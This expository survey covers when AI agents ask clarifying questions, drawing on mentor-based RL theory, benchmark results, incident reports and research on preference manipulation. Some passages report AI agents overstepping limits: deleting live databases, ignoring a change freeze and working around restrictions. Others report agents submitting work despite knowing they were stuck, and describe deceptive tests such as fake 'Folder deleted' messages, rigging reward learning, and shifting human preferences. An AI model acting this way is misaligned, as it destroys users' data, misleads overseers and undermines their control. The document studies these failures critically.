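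At regular intervals the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action can't be a trap, because a sane advisor never enters one. If not, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

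Suppose the overseer sometimes archives under each of the hypotheses D, A and P, but deletes only under D. The assistant may then archive by itself, but must delegate deletions until it has dropped A and P. It drops a hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Any such threshold creates a small risk of dropping the true hypothesis.

If the agent plans about H rounds ahead, its average regret shrinks like H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million rounds, these factors are about 3% and 32, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. The constants grow so quickly that doubling the number of hypotheses requires a horizon about 64 times longer for the same bound on regret.

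This agent can perform much better than its advisor. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane, and the agent can still learn which action yields the most reward. But the agent has to know the reward function, and an assistant given an ambiguous instruction doesn't know it.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers that case. Only the advisor knows the reward function, so the set-up is a special case of an assistance game. It also demands more of the advisor, whose most likely action has to be the best one, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. An overseer who usually archives out of habit, even when deletion would be better, would be sane but not meet this requirement.

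### If nobody can answer

The overseer in the folder example is in a meeting, so the assistant may have to manage without a mentor for a while. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either act or abstain. Abstaining always scores 0, while acting scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is better than abstaining in the most familiar situation, and that the score for acting can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

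They prove that an agent which always acts in the first round, to see what happens, can have infinite expected regret, but only if situations are occasionally extremely unfamiliar. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around what is familiar, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm. The trusted region is larger for longer runs. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero.

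If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, and the agent can only keep abstaining. Abstaining also has to be safe, and waiting for the meeting to end might not be if there is an audit at noon.

### What the theorems ask of a real mentor

Guarantees that rely on a mentor don't ensure that the agent is any safer than the mentor. A mentor who makes an irreparable mistake in one of every 10,000 decisions, on average, has a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe over 1,000 decisions. An agent that copied this mentor perfectly would run the same risk, yet its regret would be zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

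A mentor in these models chooses the action, so they only have to know something safe to do, whereas someone clicking "approve" has to recognise every dangerous request. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code might do much better if they wrote the commands themselves, but that would take more of their time. A mentor may also have to take over in a situation they would never have got into. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an open question, because their guarantee requires mentors to stay safe even after other policies have been acting.

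Another difficulty is that all of the models with a mentor assume help arrives before the agent has to act. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that people may respond too slowly and that asking may become impractical when one person supervises too many agents. If each agent makes one decision a minute and asks for help with 10% of them, and each answer takes a minute, a mentor working without a break can serve at most ten agents. Plaut suggests that agents do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives.

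The theorems that rely on similarity also assume that the agent recognises unfamiliar situations without error. Experiments don't yet show that agents can do this. Plaut describes a later version of the CoinRun experiments in which the agent could hand over to an expert for the rest of the level. Two established kinds of novelty detector did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which makes a request more likely the longer a level lasts. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent with the wrong goal of deleting files could ask for help after it had already deleted them.

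Agents can't count on repairing the damage afterwards, either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs of AI agents. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time, whether or not they noticed it. When operating a computer, they recovered 18% of the time if they noticed the mistake and 16% if they didn't.

About 75% of the agents' unsafe actions were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Almost none of these actions were necessary for the task, so the agents could have avoided most of this harm by leaving them out, which requires neither a mentor nor a theoretical guarantee.

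## Do today's language models ask when they should?

Guarantees that rely on a mentor assume that the agent asks for help when it needs it, but language models often don't. In tests from 2025 and 2026, most models filled gaps in their instructions by guessing, even where a wrong guess could do serious damage. The models have a way to ask, since coding agents such as Claude Code come with a tool for asking the user questions.

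To measure this behaviour, researchers take a task with a known correct result, remove some of the information and check whether the model asks for it. A program usually plays the user.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each one to a vague summary, and a simulated user with the full report could answer questions about it. The researchers gave coding agents either the full report or the summary, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that asking was critical to success. Without any such prompt, the models almost never asked.

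| Model | Vague reports it didn't ask about, neutral prompt | Full reports it asked about, neutral prompt | Vague reports it didn't ask about, strongest prompt | Full reports it asked about, strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
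| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and Deepseek ask less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixes about as many fully described problems as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model that codes well may still fail to ask when it should. The missing information should have been easy to notice, because the summaries lacked the code snippets and error messages that real vague reports often include.

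When models did ask, the answers helped. In a separate experiment that required questions, success on the vague reports rose by up to 74% compared with working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 usually read the code first, then asked roughly four questions about points it couldn't settle by itself. Qwen asked roughly six and learned about as much. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

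### Gaps that appear during the work

A vague summary looks vague from the start, but many gaps in a task become visible only once the work is under way. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks around such gaps. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" but isn't told what counts as quick. Each task has three to five gaps, and the agent has to resolve all of them to pass. It can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about the gaps.

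The table shows how often each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first when it had all the information and then when it had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Database tasks, all information | Database tasks, must ask | Gaps it asked about | Coding tasks, all information | Coding tasks, must ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
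| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Part of this collapse is arithmetic, because an assistant that asks about most of what it doesn't know can still fail most of the time when every gap matters. If it asks about each of four gaps independently with a probability of 61%, it covers all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of covering all four in at least one of them, which is close to Claude's result on the database tasks.

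The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected a gap and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but only 36% of its questions there were about a real gap. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This happened in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures on the database tasks. Recognising uncertainty and acting on it seem to be separate skills.

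The models also had to discover the gaps. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the task and ask questions. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will miss most gaps of this kind.

### When the missing piece is a rule

The court order in the folder example is a rule that nobody mentioned to the assistant. In October 2026, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of omission with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. Each of its 48 tasks had one complete version and six that left the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. With five models, four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and runs its tools) and three repetitions, this came to 20,160 runs.

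| What the instruction left out | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, estimate if someone had answered the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents without a clear goal often stopped, and some of them asked. Agents that weren't given the rules finished as many tasks as usual but broke a rule in nearly every run. They were hardly to blame for breaking rules that nobody had stated, but the harm is the same. They could have asked whether anything was off limits, but they rarely did.

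The last column is an estimate because nobody replied to the agents during the experiment. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that one reply would have supplied all the missing information, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

On average, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, mainly because of NullClaw, so designers may be able to make an agent ask more often without retraining it.

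### Higher stakes, same behaviour

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were hardly more likely to ask as the possible damage grew, although in theory they should be. The researchers based 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code and rolling back releases, on documented incidents and software behaviour. Each task came in 32 wordings, which varied how clearly the instruction described the action, how clearly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared live system. With all confirmation prompts switched off, the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared system.

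A vague target made much more difference. When agents acted on an instruction that named a unique target, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and they changed the wrong object 75.1% of the time.

Agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A high risk doesn't leave a missing detail to ask about, so it doesn't prompt a question. If this is right, the folder assistant might ask "Which folder?" when there are two old projects, but not "Are you sure?" when there is only one and deletion is permanent.

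Overall, the share of runs in which an agent asked ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The rate also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The study used only two levels of risk, and two of its three models were small, so larger models may react more strongly to danger.

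### Asking too late

An agent that asks may still ask at the wrong moment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how much the timing matters. The researchers removed information from 84 task variants and prevented the agents from asking for it. They inserted a user message with the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. For comparison, the agents also did each task with all the information from the start, and without ever receiving the missing information. The experiment used four models and took more than 6,000 runs.

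The study expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on it)

In the folder example, an answer that fully reveals the overseer's intent is worth 4.4 at the start and at most 2.2 once half the assistant's actions depend on a guess. A single delete command would reduce the answer's value to zero.

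The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require choosing and using tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has code-repair tasks.

| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input data | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
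| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input data | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the short tasks, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. An agent that has built everything for the wrong file format has to start again. Answers about input data lost value more slowly, perhaps because an agent that doesn't know which table to use can learn something by looking at the tables.

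The study's figures only partly support its summary's claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints left agents better off than no answer. Each SWE-Bench Pro figure rests on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, though, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little. The clearest support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where a late answer about input data left agents worse off than no answer. A third benchmark, which simulates office work, was so hard that timing made no clear difference.

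The researchers also ran 300 sessions of that office work in which models could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three had read a prompt warning that critical information might be missing, so they might have asked less without it. The questions came late for a missing goal, but early enough for some missing inputs.

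### How ratings can reward a guess

A model learns to guess if guessing earns more reward than asking, which can easily happen when people rate one reply at a time. Suppose a rater gives a reply 1 if it does what they wanted and 0 if it doesn't, and gives a clarifying question 0.5 because it might be useful but hasn't achieved anything yet. In the folder example, deleting everything earns 0.6 on average, so training favours deletion over the question. If the rater instead judged the finished conversation and subtracted 0.1 for the trouble of answering, asking would earn 0.9.

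Training on automatic tests of task completion can discourage questions even more. If nobody replies, a question earns no reward, so any guess with some chance of being right does better. Trinh and colleagues point out that neither kind of training penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

They also tried rewarding the questions themselves. Their model, Qwen3 32B, gained 0.3 for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Counting only the first two amounts, asking a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and passed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests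 that it had learned something general about when to ask. However, the method needs a complete list of the gaps in each task, which real instructions don't include.

### Paying for questions that change the result

Other methods reward a question for what its answer makes possible. STaR-GATE, from 2024, favours questions whose answers make a good personalised response more likely. But a helpful answer isn't always necessary, because the model might have done just as well without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, address this by comparing asking directly with carrying on:

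1. The method stops a simulated conversation at some point and holds the user's hidden goal fixed.
2. From there, the model continues twice without an added question, though it may still decide to ask one itself.
3. It also continues up to three times after asking a specific question, usually trying two different questions.
4. The average score after a question, minus the average score without one, is the value of that question.
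5. These results train both the model and a small controller, which learns to predict the value of a question.
6. The process repeats as the model improves, because a better model may need some answers less and make better use of others.

In actual use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

In the folder example, an assistant that carries on without asking will archive. Asking first and using the answer well gains it 6 points under D, none under A and 8 under P, for an average of 4.4, as before. CLEAT can estimate this average by trial, without calculating any probabilities, as long as its simulated users want deletion, archiving and removal of duplicates in realistic proportions. It also measures how much the answer helps this particular model, so the estimate is zero if the model ignores answers.

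The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model. One of the benchmarks, IN3, mixes vague instructions with clear ones. After training with CLEAT, the model asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions. It could have scored higher on that measure by asking about everything. Judgement accuracy is more informative because it also counts whether the model goes ahead when an instruction is clear. The CLEAT-trained model's judgement accuracy was 83.95%, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 77.47% for the best alternative, which learned from examples of good conversations.

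Rewarding a model only for the results of whole conversations was not enough to teach it when to ask. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task outcomes left judgement accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.05%. CollabLLM, which includes later turns of a conversation in its reward, reached 67.90%. The model may need the direct comparison between asking and not asking to learn when a question helps.

The experiments also illustrate the difference between how informative a question is and how valuable it is. When the researchers used information gain to choose which questions to try during training, results on airline customer service fell from 26.7% without guidance to 23.3%. With CLEAT's measure, they rose to 35.0%. The informative questions may have used up turns the model needed for the task.

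A model that asks at the right time may still not learn everything it needs. On another benchmark, AskMind, the trained model resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, up from 24.2%. All the users were simulated, and the method requires several attempts from the same point with the same user. A developer can arrange this in a simulation, but after a model deletes a real folder, the developer can't return the overseer to their earlier state of mind and have the model ask a question instead.

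### When the agent already knows the limit

Better questions help an agent that doesn't know what its overseer wants. Some well-known accidents had a different cause.

The 2026 accident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, looks like a case of unclear scope. According to Ji and colleagues, an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, but acted on the live system and deleted the company's database and backups. The user meant the task to stay within the copy, but the instruction didn't enforce this. Asking "Does this include the live system?" could have prevented the loss.

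The Replit accident of July 2025, by contrast, is mainly evidence of an agent disregarding a known limit. A coding agent wiped a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, said he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent may have misjudged the state of the database, but the instruction left little doubt that it needed permission to delete the data.

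In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that works around a restriction has already run into it, so these cases suggest that Claude disregarded a limit more than that it was unsure what its overseers intended. It could still have been unsure whether they would want it to continue, and stopping to ask would have settled that.

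Agents usually respect stated rules, doing so in 98.7% of the AM-Bench runs with complete instructions. But at that rate, an agent that performs thousands of tasks will still break some rules, and training it to detect ambiguity won't help when the rule is clear. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system intercept destructive commands, such as deleting a whole folder, and either block them or require confirmation from outside the agent. This works whether the agent has misunderstood the instruction or ignored it.

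## Can a test distort the answer it is meant to find?

An assistant that asks at the right moment can still get a false answer, because the test itself may mislead the overseer about what is happening or change what they want. Even if it does neither, the assistant may misread the reply. Better statistics can help with misreading, but they can't make up for deceiving the overseer.

### Tests that mislead the overseer

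Suppose the assistant leaves the old project folder untouched but displays the message "Folder deleted" and waits to see whether the overseer objects. This would reveal as much as a real deletion without losing any files, so it would pass any safety check that covers only data loss. But the overseer might spend the afternoon trying to recover files that were never deleted.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an AI can have a reason to run such tests even if it fully shares the user's goals. They study assistance games in which the user and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI interferes with the user's observations if it chooses an action that tells the user less than another action with the same effects would have.

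In one of their examples, a user has to pick one of two computers in a cluster to run a job. Each computer is optimised either for graphics processors (GPUs) or for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the AI knows neither preference. Later, the AI will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user. Both computers available now are CPU machines, but the AI can make one look like a GPU machine and see which one the user picks.

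Suppose the right type of machine is worth 10 points for the later job and the right brand is worth 1 point for today's job. At the start, the AI considers every preference equally likely.

| What the AI does | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows both computers as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Asks a question that costs c | 1 | 10 | 11 − c |

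If the AI shows the truth, a user who simply picks a favourite reveals only a brand preference, and the AI has to guess later. With the disguise, the same user reveals the preference the AI needs later, but gets the right brand only half the time. If the AI can't ask, the disguise is therefore its best response to this user. The user could instead use today's choice as a code, with the left-hand computer meaning "I like GPUs", but would have to agree on the code with the AI beforehand and sometimes give up the preferred brand.

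Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person and the AI can send each other messages without limit or penalty, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the AI hides nothing and the person chooses what they prefer, taking what they see at face value. Messages from the AI alone aren't enough, because only the person has the missing information.

In the table, asking is better than the disguise only if the penalty for asking is less than half a point. Emmons and colleagues accept that communication takes time and effort, and they expect people and AI systems to sometimes fail to understand each other. They also argue that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the disguise reveals only one preference, which a single question would also reveal.

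The table also leaves out the chance that the user discovers the disguise. If asking a question lowers the score by 1 point, the disguise scores only 0.5 points higher. A 5% chance of discovery would cancel that advantage if the user then stopped trusting the AI and lost help worth 10 points.

An AI may also hold back details to prevent mistakes. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the right setting, and the full manual also gives its value. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person scores 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because people in this model make more mistakes when they know little is at stake. For the same reason, an assistant could deliberately leave details out of its preview of the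 folder.

### Tests that let the AI choose its own goal

In an assistance game, the AI can discover what the overseer wants but can't change it. Other ways of learning a goal don't have this protection. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. They compare such an agent to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking earns 10 points and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child earns most by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen a career by choosing whom to ask.

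A learning process like this is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. If no action can change that average, the process is unriggable. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so that the agent can only find out what they are.

| What the child believes | What depends on whom the child asks | Learning process |
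|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | The career if the parents disagree, but not the overall odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black in a chess game, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The rule is still equally likely to reward a win for White or a win for Black, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

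A riggable agent may choose an action that scores worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother deducts 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for following the father's advice. Yet asking the father and then taking the same career would have scored higher under either reward function. An agent may also avoid a question whose answer it already knows. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks. It calculates an expected value of 5 for heading straight for the banker's money, but at most 1 if it asks first.

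These agents go wrong because an answer creates their goal instead of giving evidence about it. An assistant that applies Bayes' rule to D, A and P gains nothing by consulting a colleague who says "delete" to everything, because it already knows the answer will carry no information. It also can't expect a question to shift its belief in a particular direction on average. When it asks "delete or archive?", it has a 57% chance of hearing "delete" and a 43% chance of hearing "archive". Weighted by those chances, the two possible posteriors for D average 0.6, the same as the prior. If an assistant can predict which way a test will shift its beliefs on average, either the test or the beliefs need fixing.

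Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If you tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If you instead tell it to maximise what someone would have written had you never switched it on, writing its own note achieves nothing.

The researchers tested this in a small grid, where the correct career was the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent with the hypothetical goal scored 0.9, while the ordinary agent avoided asking and scored −0.1. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer and scored 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent with the hypothetical goal. But the researchers had to decide that the mother's answer counted. In an office, the assistant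 would also have to predict what the overseer would have said in a conversation that never happened.

### Tests that change what people want

Even that remedy assumes that the person's original wishes are the right ones to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption and let the AI's actions change the person's reward function. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the AI scores every moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment, and leaving him alone scores zero, showing him such content for T rounds earns:

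−100 + 100 × (T − 1)

The total is positive from the third round onwards, so an AI that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him. A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, a short-sighted system may favour clickbait because it attracts attention now and the loss of trust comes later.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the AI will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Scoring by his final preferences rewards the AI for manipulating him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction,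 and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

The same problem can arise in an office. If the assistant warns that storage is running out before asking "delete or archive?", an overseer who wanted to archive the files might now want to delete them. Deleting everything scores −100 under the old preference and 10 under the new one, and asking more about the files can't settle which preference should count. Archiving scores 10 under the old preference and 4 under the new one, so the assistant can at least choose an option that is acceptable under both.

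*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more broadly that if an AI is judged only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, it can do equally well by respecting their choices or by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as regulating how AI influences people's preferences over time. Designers would then have to decide which changes to people's preferences an AI may cause, as well as which preferences it should satisfy.

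A single misleading test may shift a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses. In four of each person's 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person called a response they had just rejected "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

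These texts were unfamiliar, and people would probably notice more swaps that involved their own files. In earlier research on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. But Wu also cites experiments in which swapped choices influenced later ones and secretly reversed survey answers shifted people's voting intentions. An assistant that wrongly tells its overseer, "You asked me to delete these," might therefore create the preference it reports. This could happen by accident if the assistant summarized an earlier conversation badly.

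### Answers that the AI misreads

Suppose the assistant picks ten files and asks about each one, "Shall I clear this out?" The assistant means "delete", and it assumes that 20% of answers are mistakes, whatever the overseer wants. But an overseer who wants the files archived may take "clear this out" to mean "move this out of the folder". Suppose that overseers who don't want deletion therefore say yes 70% of the time, and that the assistant's overseer says yes to seven files and no to three.

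Under the assistant's model, each yes multiplies the odds of D by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. The odds started at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so they become:

1.5 × 4⁴ = 384 to 1

The assistant is now 99.7% sure that the overseer wants deletion, which is more than enough for it to delete the folder. With a correct model of how people answer this question, the odds would be:

1.5 × (0.8/0.7)⁷ × (0.2/0.3)³ ≈ 1.13 to 1

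This is a probability of 53%, so the ten answers contained hardly any information. Twenty answers in the same proportion would raise the mistaken odds to about 98,000 to 1. As with the court order, more questions make the assistant more confident in its mistake, but this time the right hypothesis was on the list.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. They constructed cases in which even a tiny error in the model leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. Such cases are contrived, because the person has to behave oddly at exactly the points the AI observes. Under a condition that many natural biases seem to satisfy, Hong and colleagues also prove a limit:

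expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The constant c is larger when the person's choices depend more sharply on the reward. Improving models of people should therefore help, but the limit is not very reassuring when an assistant expects 20% of answers to be yes and the true figure is 70%.

An AI can also give less weight to answers that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability b that a bias influenced an answer. They then set a separate rationality coefficient for that answer:

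β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the probability of bias at which an answer starts to lose much of its weight, and k is how abruptly this happens. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02, so the AI almost ignores it. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often, even when three-quarters of the training labels were biased. However, the researchers used questions with known right answers and simulated the biased labels. The AI also can't learn what the overseer meant by a suspicious yes just by discounting it.

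### Wording, order and unsettled minds

Small changes in a question can change the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge behaviour the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in existing data. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, so it may not be typical.

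The order of the options seems to matter less, at least to people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that order effects in human surveys are generally modest. But in its tests of a small language model, reversing the answer scale shifted the average answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant that tries out its questions on simulated overseers could therefore learn to correct for a bias that its real overseer hardly has.

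*compar:IA* (2026) reports that people's judgements depend disproportionately on the beginning of a response, so order within a preview may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that people who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, in which case collecting more of their answers doesn't reliably help.

People sometimes have no settled preference to find. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without an obvious pattern. An AI should follow a considered change of mind and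 ignore a lapse of attention, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

People also answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. An overseer who has never thought about the old files may be no more consistent about them, and an assistant that forces a choice will record a preference even if the overseer has none.

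Having two overseers can create a similar illusion. If one consistently wants deletion and the other consistently wants an archive, their answers may cancel out and leave D at 0.6. The assistant then appears unsure what one person wants, when it has strong evidence that two people want different things. More questions won't resolve this, and someone has to decide whose answer counts. The overseers may also agree but use words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

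### Honest tests and better questions

If the AI discloses that a label is false, the disguise serves no purpose, because the user no longer has a reason to choose by that label. The AI can get the same information honestly by asking, "If a GPU machine were free, would you prefer it?" Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could make clear when they are interfering with what users see, and let users override the interference.

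Telling overseers about a test can also change their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they approved of. Such an answer may be more useful to an assistant trying to serve its overseer than one obtained in secret, but the assistant should record which question the overseer thought they were answering.

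Consent has to come before the test. Wu's participants agreed to take part in the study but learned about the swaps only afterwards, when they received a full explanation and could withdraw their data. Researchers often accept this when the risk is minimal. An assistant that tests its overseer during ordinary work has less justification, and explaining the trick later may not restore a preference that the trick has changed. The overseer's later approval is also poor evidence, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what the AI did to him. An overseer who agrees to see false "Folder deleted" messages can't consent for colleagues who might see them too.

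Neutral wording takes little effort and would have prevented the misunderstanding over "clear this out". The assistant could ask, "Delete permanently, move to the archive, remove only the duplicates, or not sure?" Ghafouri and colleagues report that surveys produce very different results when people can say they don't know. Shuffling the options helps average out order effects across many people, but a single overseer sees only one order, which may still affect the answer.

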